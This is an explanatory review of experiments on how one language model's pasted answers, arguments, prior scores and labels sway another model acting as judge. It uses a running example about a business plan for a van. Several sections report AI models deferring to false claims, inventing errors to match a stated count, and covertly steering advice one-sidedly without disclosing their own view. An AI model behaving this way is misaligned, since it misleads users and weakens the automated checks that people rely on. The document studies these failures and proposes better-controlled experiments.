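Many questions in the eight main sets were too hard for the models to answer well on their own, and bad arguments about such questions are hard to tell from good ones. Nadia's second chatbot can check a claim about a missing budget line against the plan, but a forecast that the van breaks even in fourteen months is harder to check.

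*Position Matters More Than Channel*, a newer paper, found that adding an argument can make a false answer much more persuasive. It tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from February 2026, on 300 questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening runs. A short note in the prompt named the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose. Some prompts followed the note with a false argument that Claude Opus 5.5 had written to be as persuasive as possible.

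Without advice, Qwen got about 1% of these questions wrong. With the bare note after the options, it got 21.7% wrong, and adding the argument raised this to 40.4%. When the note came before the question, the error rate was about 14% without the argument and 67.2% with it. The extra length doesn't explain the increase, because adding unrelated everyday sentences instead of the argument lowered the error rate by 4 to 7 points.

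The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results. Llama 2 defended every option, including silly ones, while Opus 5.5 defended only the most tempting wrong answer and is probably much stronger than Qwen, the model it was meant to mislead. Qwen also wrote a few sentences of reasoning before answering, whereas the 2024 models gave only a letter. Nadia's case is closer to the newer experiment, since a current chatbot's assessment of her van is likely to be fluent and plausible even where it is wrong.

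### Confidence before and after the advice

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability are correct. In the 2024 experiment, Llama 2 and Mixtral were overconfident even without a pasted answer in the prompt. Falcon was less capable than either, but its baseline probabilities were much better calibrated. Once the prompt contained a pasted answer, Falcon became overconfident too, whether that answer was right or wrong, and with or without an explanation.

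This loss of calibration can cause problems even when the answer doesn't change. Suppose a company sends a case to a human reviewer whenever its judging model gives its answer a probability below 90%. If a pasted answer pushes the model's probabilities towards certainty, fewer cases will reach the reviewer, including fewer of the ones the model gets wrong.

Anagnostidis and Bulian also told the judging model how confident the source was. The probability the model gave the proposed answer partly followed the stated confidence, but the effect was small and the model remained very sure of its answers.

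Tone made more difference to Qwen3.5-27B. Some notes read "The answer is B", while others gave B as the probable answer but added that the writer wasn't sure. The assertive version raised the error rate by 16 points when the note stood alone and by 27 points when a false argument followed. Giving more weight to a confident adviser is sensible if confident advisers are right more often, but the calibration results suggest that this is a poor assumption when the adviser is a language model.

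The 2024 experiment also varied authority. The source model wrote its explanations as a six-year-old, a twelve-year-old, an undergraduate, a PhD student or a university professor, and the judging model took on roles from the same list. Judges in junior roles were easier to sway, regardless of the adviser's role. Judges in senior roles gave more weight to senior advisers, and the professor influenced all judges about equally. These differences were again small. They also can't be attributed to authority alone, because the source model changed its writing to suit the role. For example, as a six-year-old, it explained that some fish live in a part of the ocean that is "very, very deep".

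### Warnings and competing explanations

Anagnostidis and Bulian tried to reduce the influence by changing the prompt. They wrote three system prompts (standing instructions) that told the judging model to be critical of extra explanations, to be very critical of them, or to ignore them completely. They also tried starting the model's reply with a statement that it would disregard the opinions, and showing it five worked examples in which the judge answered correctly whatever the advice was.

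Most of these measures did little to reduce the advice's influence. With an instruction in the system prompt to ignore the advice completely, the influence of answers with explanations on Llama 2 rose slightly, from 86.5% to 89.7%. The five examples alone raised it to 95.9%. The mildest warning combined with the prepared opening worked best for Llama 2, reducing influence to 76.0% with explanations and 62.3% without. For Mixtral, the stronger warning with the same opening gave 73.5% and 68.2%.

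Even these lower figures are well above the no-effect level. A lower score isn't always better, because the influence score also includes the effect of correct advice. Further training taught the smallest Llama 2 model to ignore wrong explanations, but Ma and colleagues found in later models that training a model to resist pressure can also make it ignore good evidence.

The judging model, Mixtral, was better at telling correct explanations from incorrect ones when it was given explanations for several options at once, perhaps because it could compare them. Its accuracy was still below its baseline. If Nadia has to paste in an assessment, adding one that argues the opposite may help, but on this evidence she would do better to paste in neither.

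### When the model's own first answer is visible

In the experiments described so far, the judging model had not given its own answer before it saw the pasted one. In a real conversation, the prompt often includes the model's earlier answer as well. Kumaran and colleagues tested the effect of this in their experiment on the latitudes of cities, where the advice came from a fictitious language model with a stated accuracy. Half of the prompts showed the judging model's first answer, and the other half replaced it with "xx". Hiding the first answer isn't possible with people, because they remember what they answered.

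The table gives the share of answers that changed after opposing advice. It also gives the ratio of each model's change in confidence to the change under Bayes' rule when the model's first answer was hidden. A ratio of 1 would match Bayes' rule exactly.

| Model | Changed, first answer hidden | Changed, first answer visible | Ratio for opposing advice | Ratio for supporting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
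| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available |

All four models kept their answers more often when those answers were visible, though the difference was small for GPT-4o. The models gave far too much weight to opposing advice and only slightly too much to supporting advice. The researchers could not calculate the ratios for o1-preview because they had no access to the necessary probabilities.

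Under Bayes' rule, a model choosing between two options should switch to an adviser's answer only if its confidence in its own first answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, it usually switched at any confidence below about 92% if the adviser was 60% accurate, and below about 96% if the adviser was 70% accurate.

Seeing its own first answer made Gemma more confident, even when the prompt gave no advice. In that case, its final confidence was 0.21 too high on average, although the answer gave it no new evidence about a city's latitude. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*.

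When the advice opposed Gemma's first answer, this bias and the overreaction to the adviser partly cancelled out. Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 0.30 too low when that answer was hidden, but only 0.09 too high when it was visible. A test that used only visible answers could therefore make the model's confidence look fairly accurate, even though the model was making two large errors in opposite directions.

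To check whether the models were simply copying the pasted answer, the researchers used a task that Gemma found trivial, picking the even one of two numbers, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for answers it had actually given, so it was still processing the question.

When Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the visible first answer came from another language model of similar size, the bias disappeared. Gemma departed from the first answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that a model sticks to an answer only when the answer is its own. Similarly, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

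*Position Matters More Than Channel* reports a result that is hard to reconcile with this. It tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions the model answered correctly only some of the time. The prompt included the model's recorded reasoning and answer before the advice, either as its own earlier turn or as another participant's solution. When Qwen's first answer had been correct, including this text as its own turn reduced the effect of a bare wrong note by 22.3 points, and crediting it to another participant reduced the effect by 22.2 points.

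The difference may arise because Kumaran and colleagues showed only an answer letter, whose value depends entirely on who chose it, while Qwen's replay included several sentences of reasoning, which are useful whoever wrote them. The condition closest to Kumaran's, a bare conclusion credited to someone else, was inconclusive because about a fifth of the outputs reached the length limit.

Seeing its earlier work also made Qwen harder to correct:

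| Qwen3.5-27B on uncertain questions | No earlier answer visible | Own reasoning and answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost after a bare wrong note | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Right answers lost after a wrong note with a false argument | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a bare correct note | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a correct note with a true argument | 95.0% | 71.4% |

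Some answers changed without any advice, so not all of these changes are due to the notes. Even so, the earlier answer clearly made the model more likely to keep that answer, whether it was right or wrong. Arguments led the model to change it more often than bare notes did.

Huang and Zhang found that recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also tended to stick with an answer already in the conversation. They used short moral scenarios and inserted a verdict that the model itself gave in only a minority of runs. When the models saw this verdict alone, they returned to their usual verdict about half as often as they would have if answering afresh. When the inserted verdict came with a supporting rationale, they did so about 40% as often. The user had not objected or offered an opinion in these tests.

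If Nadia gets the second chatbot's verdict before pasting the assessment into the same conversation, the assessment will probably sway the chatbot less. But if the verdict leaves out the insurance and the assessment mentions it, the chatbot may also be slower to correct its answer.

### Older and newer models

*PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025) compared 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once in a neutral version and once with a false claim added. In medicine, for example, the claim came from "an experienced physician" who was confident that a particular wrong option was correct but gave no argument.

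The researchers report a *follow rate*, the share of questions on which the model gave the claimed answer. The rate includes questions on which the model had already made the same mistake in the neutral version. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts of each type of response, leaves those questions out.

| Model | Correct, neutral | Correct, with false claim | Follow rate | Switched to the claimed answer |
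|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 4% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 18% | 80% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57% | 29% | 61% | 48% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 81% | 50% | 44% | 38% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 74% | 57% | 33% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 71% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 76% | 10% | 4% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 91% | 88% | 8% | 5% |
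| GPT-5 | 92% | 93% | 4% | 1% |

About three-quarters of GPT-5's follow rate is probably coincidence. It gave the claimed answer 47 times, but on 35 of those questions it had chosen the same wrong answer without the claim. On the other 12, it switched to the claimed answer. It made about 100 mistakes in the neutral version, and each claim named one of three wrong options at random, so chance alone would produce around 34 matches.

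The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is therefore even larger than the follow rates suggest. On average, the claim lowered GPT-4's probability for the correct option by 0.51 and raised its probability for the incorrect option claimed by 0.69, while GPT-4.1's probabilities barely changed.

Not all recent models show this resistance. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-4.1 family, followed the claim 56% of the time, so results for the large model aren't a reliable guide for a company that uses a small, cheap one to check other models' drafts. Grok 4 Fast did much better with reasoning switched on, although its neutral accuracy was also much higher.

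The subject also mattered, with GPT-4 following 43% of false claims in elementary mathematics and 98% of those about general world facts. This fits the result of the Llama 2 maths test, since a model can work through a sum but has to recall a fact.

For the MLSys conference version of the paper, Çelebi and colleagues added 100 difficult science questions without answer options. GPT-4 adopted the false claim on 63% of them, GPT-4.1 on 27% and GPT-5 on 14%. The newer models still did better, but they adopted the false claim much more often than on the multiple-choice questions. Nadia's question is also open-ended, so the multiple-choice figures may understate her risk.

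The conference version also compares two small Qwen3.5 models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training lowered the follow rate by about 13 points in the smaller model and 27 in the larger, so this kind of deference doesn't simply come from assistant training.

### Evidence on current models

The newest models PARROT tested are now more than a year old. Its test also differs from Nadia's situation because the claim comes from a human expert, is always false and has no argument behind it. A model could score perfectly by ignoring everything its user tells it. A low follow rate also doesn't show how the model would respond to a page of plausible reasoning from another chatbot.

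The result depended heavily on such details in the 2026 experiment with Qwen3.5-27B, which used questions the model almost never missed without advice. Qwen got 6.6% of them wrong when another participant hesitantly suggested a wrong answer after the options, and 90.0% wrong when the session's organiser asserted the wrong answer before the question and added a false argument. A single follow rate for Qwen would therefore mean little without the exact prompt.

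Current models also differ greatly in how easily they change their answers. *Position Matters More Than Channel* cites work by Abhinav Kumar and Paras Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers, but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In Huang and Zhang's moral scenarios, a user's fairly confident opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 5 change its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than in the matched control, but had no effect on Claude Opus 5.

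None of these newer experiments tests a leading model with the full 2024 design, in which a source model argues for every option. The high influence scores for Llama 2, Mixtral and Falcon shouldn't be applied to today's best systems, some of which now barely change their answers when given a bare false claim. These experiments leave largely untested how those systems respond to a well-written false argument from an equally capable model, which is the case closest to Nadia's.

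## Measuring how an earlier score changes a new one

When an automated loop sends a revised draft back for scoring, the judging model may still see the previous draft's score. Suppose Nadia adds insurance to her budget and asks the second chatbot to score the revised plan. The first chatbot's "7 out of 10" for the plan without insurance is still in the conversation. If seeing that score makes the second chatbot give the revised plan an 8 instead of a 9, Nadia will underestimate how much she has improved it.

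A loop of grading and revision can work without showing the grader the earlier scores. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven current models wrote and graded projects over three rounds. The grader received the scoring criteria, the project's files and a report on whether the code ran, while the earlier scores went only to the writer. The average score rose from 59% to 76%, so a grader that stuck close to its first score would have hidden much of the improvement.

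Alexander also had each grader score the same final project three times. The three scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average, and about half of the changes from one round to the next were no larger than that. An old score in the prompt might make repeated scores vary less, which would make a grader look more reliable without making it more accurate.

### Twenty texts with and without a prior score

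Kapetanovic and colleagues at the communications company Infobip tested how a record of earlier attempts affects a judging model's scores. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. They asked for competent but unexceptional work and replaced any text that was uniformly excellent or poor. Eight other models then scored the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

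One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. Another added a notice that the text was a revision. The version with the full record included the notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score" that the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. They used only failing scores because the kind of loop they had in mind rescores only drafts that fail.

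The text was the same in all three prompt versions, so nobody had revised it. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, prompt version and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens). They used four temperatures and made 192,000 calls in total.

The table compares the full record with the prompt that had no metadata. The intervals come from resampling the texts.

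| Judging model | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 points |
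| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt contained the record. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell the most, but its wide interval means the size of the drop depended heavily on the text. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect on its scores or pass rate. Model size doesn't explain this, because the smaller Llama 3.2 3B's scores changed by a quarter of a point and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B's scores hardly changed.

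A small drop in score can change a pass to a fail when the score is near the pass mark. Gemma 2 9B's average score fell by less than a third as much as Llama 3.2 3B's, but its pass rate fell by almost twice as much. A company that uses the judge only to accept or reject drafts should therefore measure changes in decisions as well as scores.

The revision notice alone generally lowered scores by less than the full record did. Temperature made little difference. The type of task mattered more, with an average drop of 0.05 points for code review, 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual answers. Whether a model can check the work doesn't seem to explain this pattern, since models can check both code and factual answers, and factual answers had the largest drop. There were only five texts of each type, so the differences may come from the particular texts.

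Scores close to 5, the top of the scale, have more room to fall than to rise, so the average could drop even if the record only made the scores more erratic. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 60 combinations of model and text with an average baseline score between 3 and 4.5. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23, so the upper limit of the scale can't be the whole explanation.

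### Whether the size of the old score matters

If a judging model treats an earlier score as evidence about the text, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than one of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, chosen because it was likely to show a strong effect. The piece's average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with the full record.

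The researchers could also see the probability GPT-4.1 gave each possible first digit of the score. Without metadata, the probability was 0.926 for a 5 and 0.074 for a 4. With the full record, the probability of a 4 was almost exactly 1, whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

The presence of the record therefore mattered more than the number in it, at least for this text, possibly because every prior score was below the pass mark and so implied that an earlier judge had rejected the text. The attempt number or the layout of the record could also have caused the drop.

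Results from three Llama models only partly supported this pattern. Llama 3.2 3B's average score fell by 0.12, and the size of the prior score again made little difference. The scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B changed by less than 0.02. These two models responded equally to high and low prior scores only because they barely responded to either.

### What a flat response can hide

GPT-4.1 behaved differently on a summary about relativity. Kapetanovic and colleagues used it to test two possible remedies. One was an instruction for GPT-4.1 to analyse each scoring criterion separately before giving a score. The other was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and notices of revision. They tested each with and without the record, using the same four prior scores.

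| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Score without record | Score with record | Change | Rise in new score per extra point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With no extra instruction, raising the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 raised the new score for this text by about 0.8 points. With the warning, the new score barely depended on the prior score, but the record still lowered the new score by 0.46 points on average. An experimenter who checked only whether higher prior scores led to higher new scores would wrongly conclude that the warning had removed the bias.

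A simple equation separates the two effects. If $r$ is the average score without the record, $a$ is the prior score and $r'(a)$ is the average new score after the model has seen $a$, then

$$r'(a)-r=\alpha+\beta\,(a-r)$$

The term $\beta$ is how far the model moves toward the prior score, as a share of the distance to it, and $\alpha$ is a constant shift that the record causes regardless of the prior score. A model is unaffected only if both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are close to zero.

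The four prior scores averaged about 2.5. With no extra instruction, GPT-4.1's own score for the summary was 1.77 points higher than that average. Moving 27% of the way toward the average lowers the score by 0.47, which accounts for the whole observed change and leaves $\alpha$ slightly above zero. With the warning, $\beta$ is about zero and $\alpha$ is about −0.47, so the warning replaced a bias that depended on the prior score with a constant reduction of about the same average size.

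The table also shows why each remedy needs its own baseline. The warning raised GPT-4.1's scores in general, adding 0.26 even when there was no record in the prompt. The rise from 3.82 to 4.04 with the record present therefore can't be taken as a recovery of about half the original drop.

Step-by-step analysis increased the drop by almost half. This result comes from one model and one text, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes anchoring worse in general. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning reduced anchoring somewhat, although the usual remedies didn't remove it.

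### Wrong labels on real messages

A label can act as an anchor, just as a score can. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. Human reviewers had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited content. An older classifier, based on Llama 3 8B, had labelled 222 of them incorrectly and 219 correctly.

The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to rejudge the 222 messages that the classifier had mislabelled. It gave the correct label to 21.6% of them when it saw no earlier label, 23.0% when it saw a notice of revision, and 11.3% when it saw the full record with the classifier's wrong label. Showing the full record therefore prevented about half of the corrections.

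Of the messages the classifier mislabelled, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label to 65.8% without seeing the classifier's label and to 81.5% when it was shown that label. Removing the old label can make the second judgement more independent, but it can't remove errors that both models make.

The researchers assigned a wrong label to each of the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, and put these wrong labels in the record. Without the record, GPT-4.1 judged 167 of the messages correctly. With the record, it changed 17 of those 167 judgements (10.2%) to the assigned wrong label. Random variation probably explains few of these changes, because the total number of messages that GPT-4.1 gave the assigned wrong label rose from 25 to 41.

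The table shows how the two remedies performed on the messages. Each pair of figures gives the result without the record, then the result with a wrong label in the record.

| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Classifier's errors corrected | Accuracy on the other messages | Correct judgements that became the assigned wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% → 11.3% | 76.3% → 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 36.9% → 22.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
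| Warning | 29.7% → 22.5% | 74.4% → 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

The warning worked much better here than it did on the summary. It left no overall loss of accuracy on the messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, although the uncertainty interval includes changes of about 5 points in either direction. Even with the warning, the wrong label reduced corrections by about 7 points. Step-by-step analysis helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the classifier's errors but made its judgements of the other messages less accurate.

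Kapetanovic and colleagues never showed GPT-4.1 a correct label, so their experiment measures the harm from a wrong label but not the benefit from a correct one. In the real system, the record would have contained the correct label for 219 of the 441 messages. GPT-4.1's own judgements were right for about 49% of the messages, almost the same share as the classifier's, so giving the classifier's label some weight could be reasonable. The net effect of including the label in the prompt remains unknown.

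### High scores and other wordings

The experiment with 20 texts has three further gaps. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so the results don't show whether a high score would raise the new one. Each task had only one text, so the results don't show how the effect changes with the quality of the work. No prompt contained an irrelevant number, so the results also don't show whether the words "prior score" matter. Other experiments fill some of these gaps, though with different tasks and mostly smaller models.

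A high score in the prompt can raise a model's judgement. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, used 98 research papers from the health professions that human specialists had scored from 1 to 4. When the prompt included the specialists' score as a guide, the study's main test model corrected 31 of the 68 scores that had been too low and 38 of the 82 that had been too high, about 46% in each case. The written reviews also put more emphasis on a paper's strengths when the guide raised its score.

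Preiss and Yang also gave models each of the four possible scores as a guide for the same paper. The model's final score matched the guide in 31.9% of cases, which they present as evidence against simple copying. This is close to the 25% expected if a model ignored the guide and gave each paper the same score every time. But the correlation of 0.32 between the guide and the final score shows that the guides had some effect.

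One of their models was Llama 3.1 8B, which showed no clear effect in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues. Here, the specialists' score raised the model's rate of exact agreement with them by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the order of the rules, paper and output format in the prompt. The earlier result may therefore apply only to one kind of prompt and one range of scores, so a company shouldn't choose this model as a judge on the assumption that it ignores prior scores.

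The wording around a number also matters. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) printed ratings on street photographs and asked small models that can read images to score the photographs' visual appeal from 0 to 10. A printed 0 lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average score by 3.99 points, and a printed 8 raised it by 3.37. The main wording, "Rate this image as 8/10", could be read as an instruction, so a model that follows it isn't necessarily anchoring.

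Shalankin therefore compared four wordings on three of the models. "Score: 8/10" generally had the strongest effect and "Another person rated this 8/10" the weakest. A bare "8/10" had no significant effect on Gemma 4 E4B, but the other wordings, which gave the number a meaning, did. Asking the models to analyse the photograph step by step didn't remove the effect.

In some tasks, changing a number in the prompt shifts some models' answers by almost the same amount. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. One prompt overstated the number of errors by two and another understated it by two, a difference of four. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported between 3.3 and 3.7 more errors when given the higher number. Two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more.

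Yang's prompts presented the number as a fact ("This text has exactly 6 errors"), so the models may simply have followed the instruction to find that many. The result can still be harmful. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o corrected only one when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it repeated that correction and invented five errors.

Even a correct count can make a model look better than it is. In a test with 83 passages, giving models the correct count raised their agreement with it by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but improved their corrections by only 0.04. If Nadia told the second chatbot that the first had found five problems, she might get a list of five without learning whether they were the right ones.

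A judging model that ignores an earlier score may still be inaccurate. The Gemini models consistently reported too few errors, regardless of the prompt. A model can ignore the score because it evaluates the work carefully, or because it gives much the same answer to everything.

Scores attached to examples raise a similar problem. Many scoring prompts include a reference answer with its score to show the judging model what good work looks like. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added a reference answer labelled "Score 5" and found that it changed between 35% and 49% of the scores that five models gave. The design doesn't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the answer itself, and reading that answer may have helped the models notice real faults in the work they were scoring.

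Li and colleagues also changed details of the prompt that should have no effect. On one set of responses, GPT-4o changed 46% of its scores when the prompt included the reference answer, 17% when Roman numerals replaced the digits on the scale, and 24% when the score descriptions ran from 5 down to 1. A test of how an earlier score affects a new one needs controls for such changes in format, because a change in 20% of scores may have nothing to do with the earlier score.

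### Irrelevant numbers and confidence

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, use a closer control to isolate the effect of the number. They took 100 factual questions with numerical answers, each with nine possible answers. Before each question, they put a sentence that described a slot machine and included a number. In the control, they replaced that number with a string of Xs of the same token length.

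The slot-machine number shifted the answers of all four models tested. Each shift is the change in a model's average answer, weighted by the model's probabilities, as a share of the range of possible answers. In the assistant version of Qwen 2.5 7B, a low number moved the average down by 14% of the range and a high number moved it up by 20%. In the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, the shifts were 6% down and 2% up. Part of an earlier score's effect could therefore come from having any number in the prompt.

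Owusu and colleagues also describe earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, and that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. A judge that keeps its score after seeing an earlier one may therefore be confident rather than correct. Guo and colleagues similarly found that suggested answers changed a model's answer more often when its earlier samples had disagreed with each other.

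A model's score can shift even when the model is highly confident in it. For the creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave a probability of 0.926 to a score beginning with 5, but the record still moved nearly all of that probability to 4. An experimenter should measure the model's baseline confidence on each text and check whether it predicts the size of the shift.

### A better-controlled experiment

A new experiment could separate these causes by giving every full record the same layout, with one line for the prior score and another for something irrelevant, such as the time the draft spent in a queue. The number then moves from one line to the other. Each judging model would score every text in a fresh context with these versions of the prompt:

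| Version of the prompt | Prior score | Queue time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | absent | absent | Baseline judgement |
| Revision notice | absent | absent | Effect of calling the text a revision |
| Empty record | XX | XX seconds | Effect of the layout and attempt number |
| Irrelevant number | XX | 1.5 seconds | Effect of any number |
| Low prior score | 1.5 | XX seconds | Downward anchoring |
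| High prior score | 4.5 | XX seconds | Upward anchoring |

The irrelevant number should also appear as 4.5 seconds, to match the high prior score. The strings of Xs should have as many tokens as the numbers they replace. If a prior score of 1.5 lowers the new score more than a queue time of 1.5 seconds does, the difference comes from presenting the number as a score.

Comparing the effects of prior scores of 3.9 and 4.1 would test whether models react to an earlier rejection. The two scores are almost equal, but the pass mark of 4 falls between them. If their effects are very different, the judging model is probably responding to the implied verdict. For each model, the experimenter can then estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the equation above, using the empty record as the baseline.

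The texts should range from poor to excellent, with several for each task. Middling texts are especially useful because their scores can move in both directions. Using 200 texts instead of 20 would cut the smallest possible standard error in the earlier example from 0.11 to about 0.035. The experimenter should run each prompt repeatedly to measure the noise, and test every remedy with all versions of the prompt.

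A separate part of the experiment should use real revisions, with an earlier judge's scores for the previous drafts and human scores for the new ones. Some of the earlier judge's scores will then be informative. If including them in the prompt brings the judging model's scores closer to the human scores, removing them would discard useful evidence.

The experimenter should also publish the prompts, choice of models and analysis plan before collecting results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, combining nine models and five questions with different system prompts, anchor distances, ways of presenting the anchor and rules for handling unusual answers. Some versions moved estimates away from the anchor, some had no effect, and others produced stronger anchoring than people usually show. A researcher who tried many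 versions and reported only a few could have supported any of these conclusions.

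## Tracing which facts and wording carry over into the verdict

Even if Nadia deletes the "7 out of 10" from the first chatbot's assessment, the facts it includes about the van and the way it describes them can change the second chatbot's verdict. The assessment doesn't mention the missing insurance, which is an example of fact selection. It would also be framing the facts if it called the lack of competitors an "untapped market".

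An experimenter should measure the effects of facts and wording separately because the errors they produce can have different causes. A judging model that approves the plan because its prompt doesn't mention insurance may have reasoned well from incomplete information. If it approves the plan only when the same facts are made to sound exciting, the model itself is biased.

### How source models change the material

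In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews. GPT-4o mini then classified the tone of each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral.

The researchers also split each original into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each part. They counted a summary as favouring the beginning if its similarity score was more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third.

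| Summarising model | Tone changed, interviews | Tone changed, reviews | Favoured the beginning, interviews | Favoured the beginning, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 14.9% | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 26.2% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 5.4% |

Summaries turned praise into criticism, or the reverse, for less than 1% of interviews and 1.6% to 4.0% of reviews. The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. The sentiment of interviews shifted in both directions between negative and neutral.

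These figures don't separate selection from framing. If a review praises a camera and then complains about its battery, the summary may turn out positive because the model dropped the complaint or because it softened it. Some of the changes may also be mistakes by GPT-4o mini. A summary that resembles the opening of a review may still be a good one, since many reviewers start with their main point. All four summarising models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may have quite different rates.

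Medicine provides clearer evidence of selection. Doctors now use AI "scribes" to turn consultations into notes, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of these notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

A source model may also slant its material towards one side. *Advising or Convincing?*, a November 2026 study of covertly steered advice, tested six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.6, on 220 contested questions about politics, morals, etiquette, software and trust in AI. When a user leaned against the side the model had chosen in a separate test, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards the model's side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't mention having a view of its own.

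All six models argued strongly for either side when the researchers asked them to, so they can set their own views aside. Claude Sonnet 5 stated its own view in 42% of its critical replies, compared with 1% for Grok 4.6. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two of the open models mostly followed whichever side the user favoured. If Nadia sounded hopeful when she asked for the first assessment, that assessment may reflect her optimism, and the second chatbot can pick it up even if she words her next question neutrally.

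The study doesn't separate the facts the models chose from the words they used, and no second model made a decision based on the advice.

### Missing facts are hard for a judging model to notice

Nadia might expect the second chatbot to spot the omission if she also pastes the plan. Fox and colleagues tested this kind of check with 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair was a complete note and a copy in which the researchers had removed, added or altered one fact. The judging models also had the transcript of the consultation.

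Across eight judge designs, the models scored the flawed copy lower than the complete note in 79% to 94% of pairs when the copy contained an added or altered fact. When the copy was missing a fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers attribute this difference to the model having text to check when a fact is added but nothing to look at when one is missing.

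Rewording the request or combining several judges' votes didn't help much. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method found only 36.9% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes, while a more cautious version found 24.6% and raised false alarms on 2.7%.

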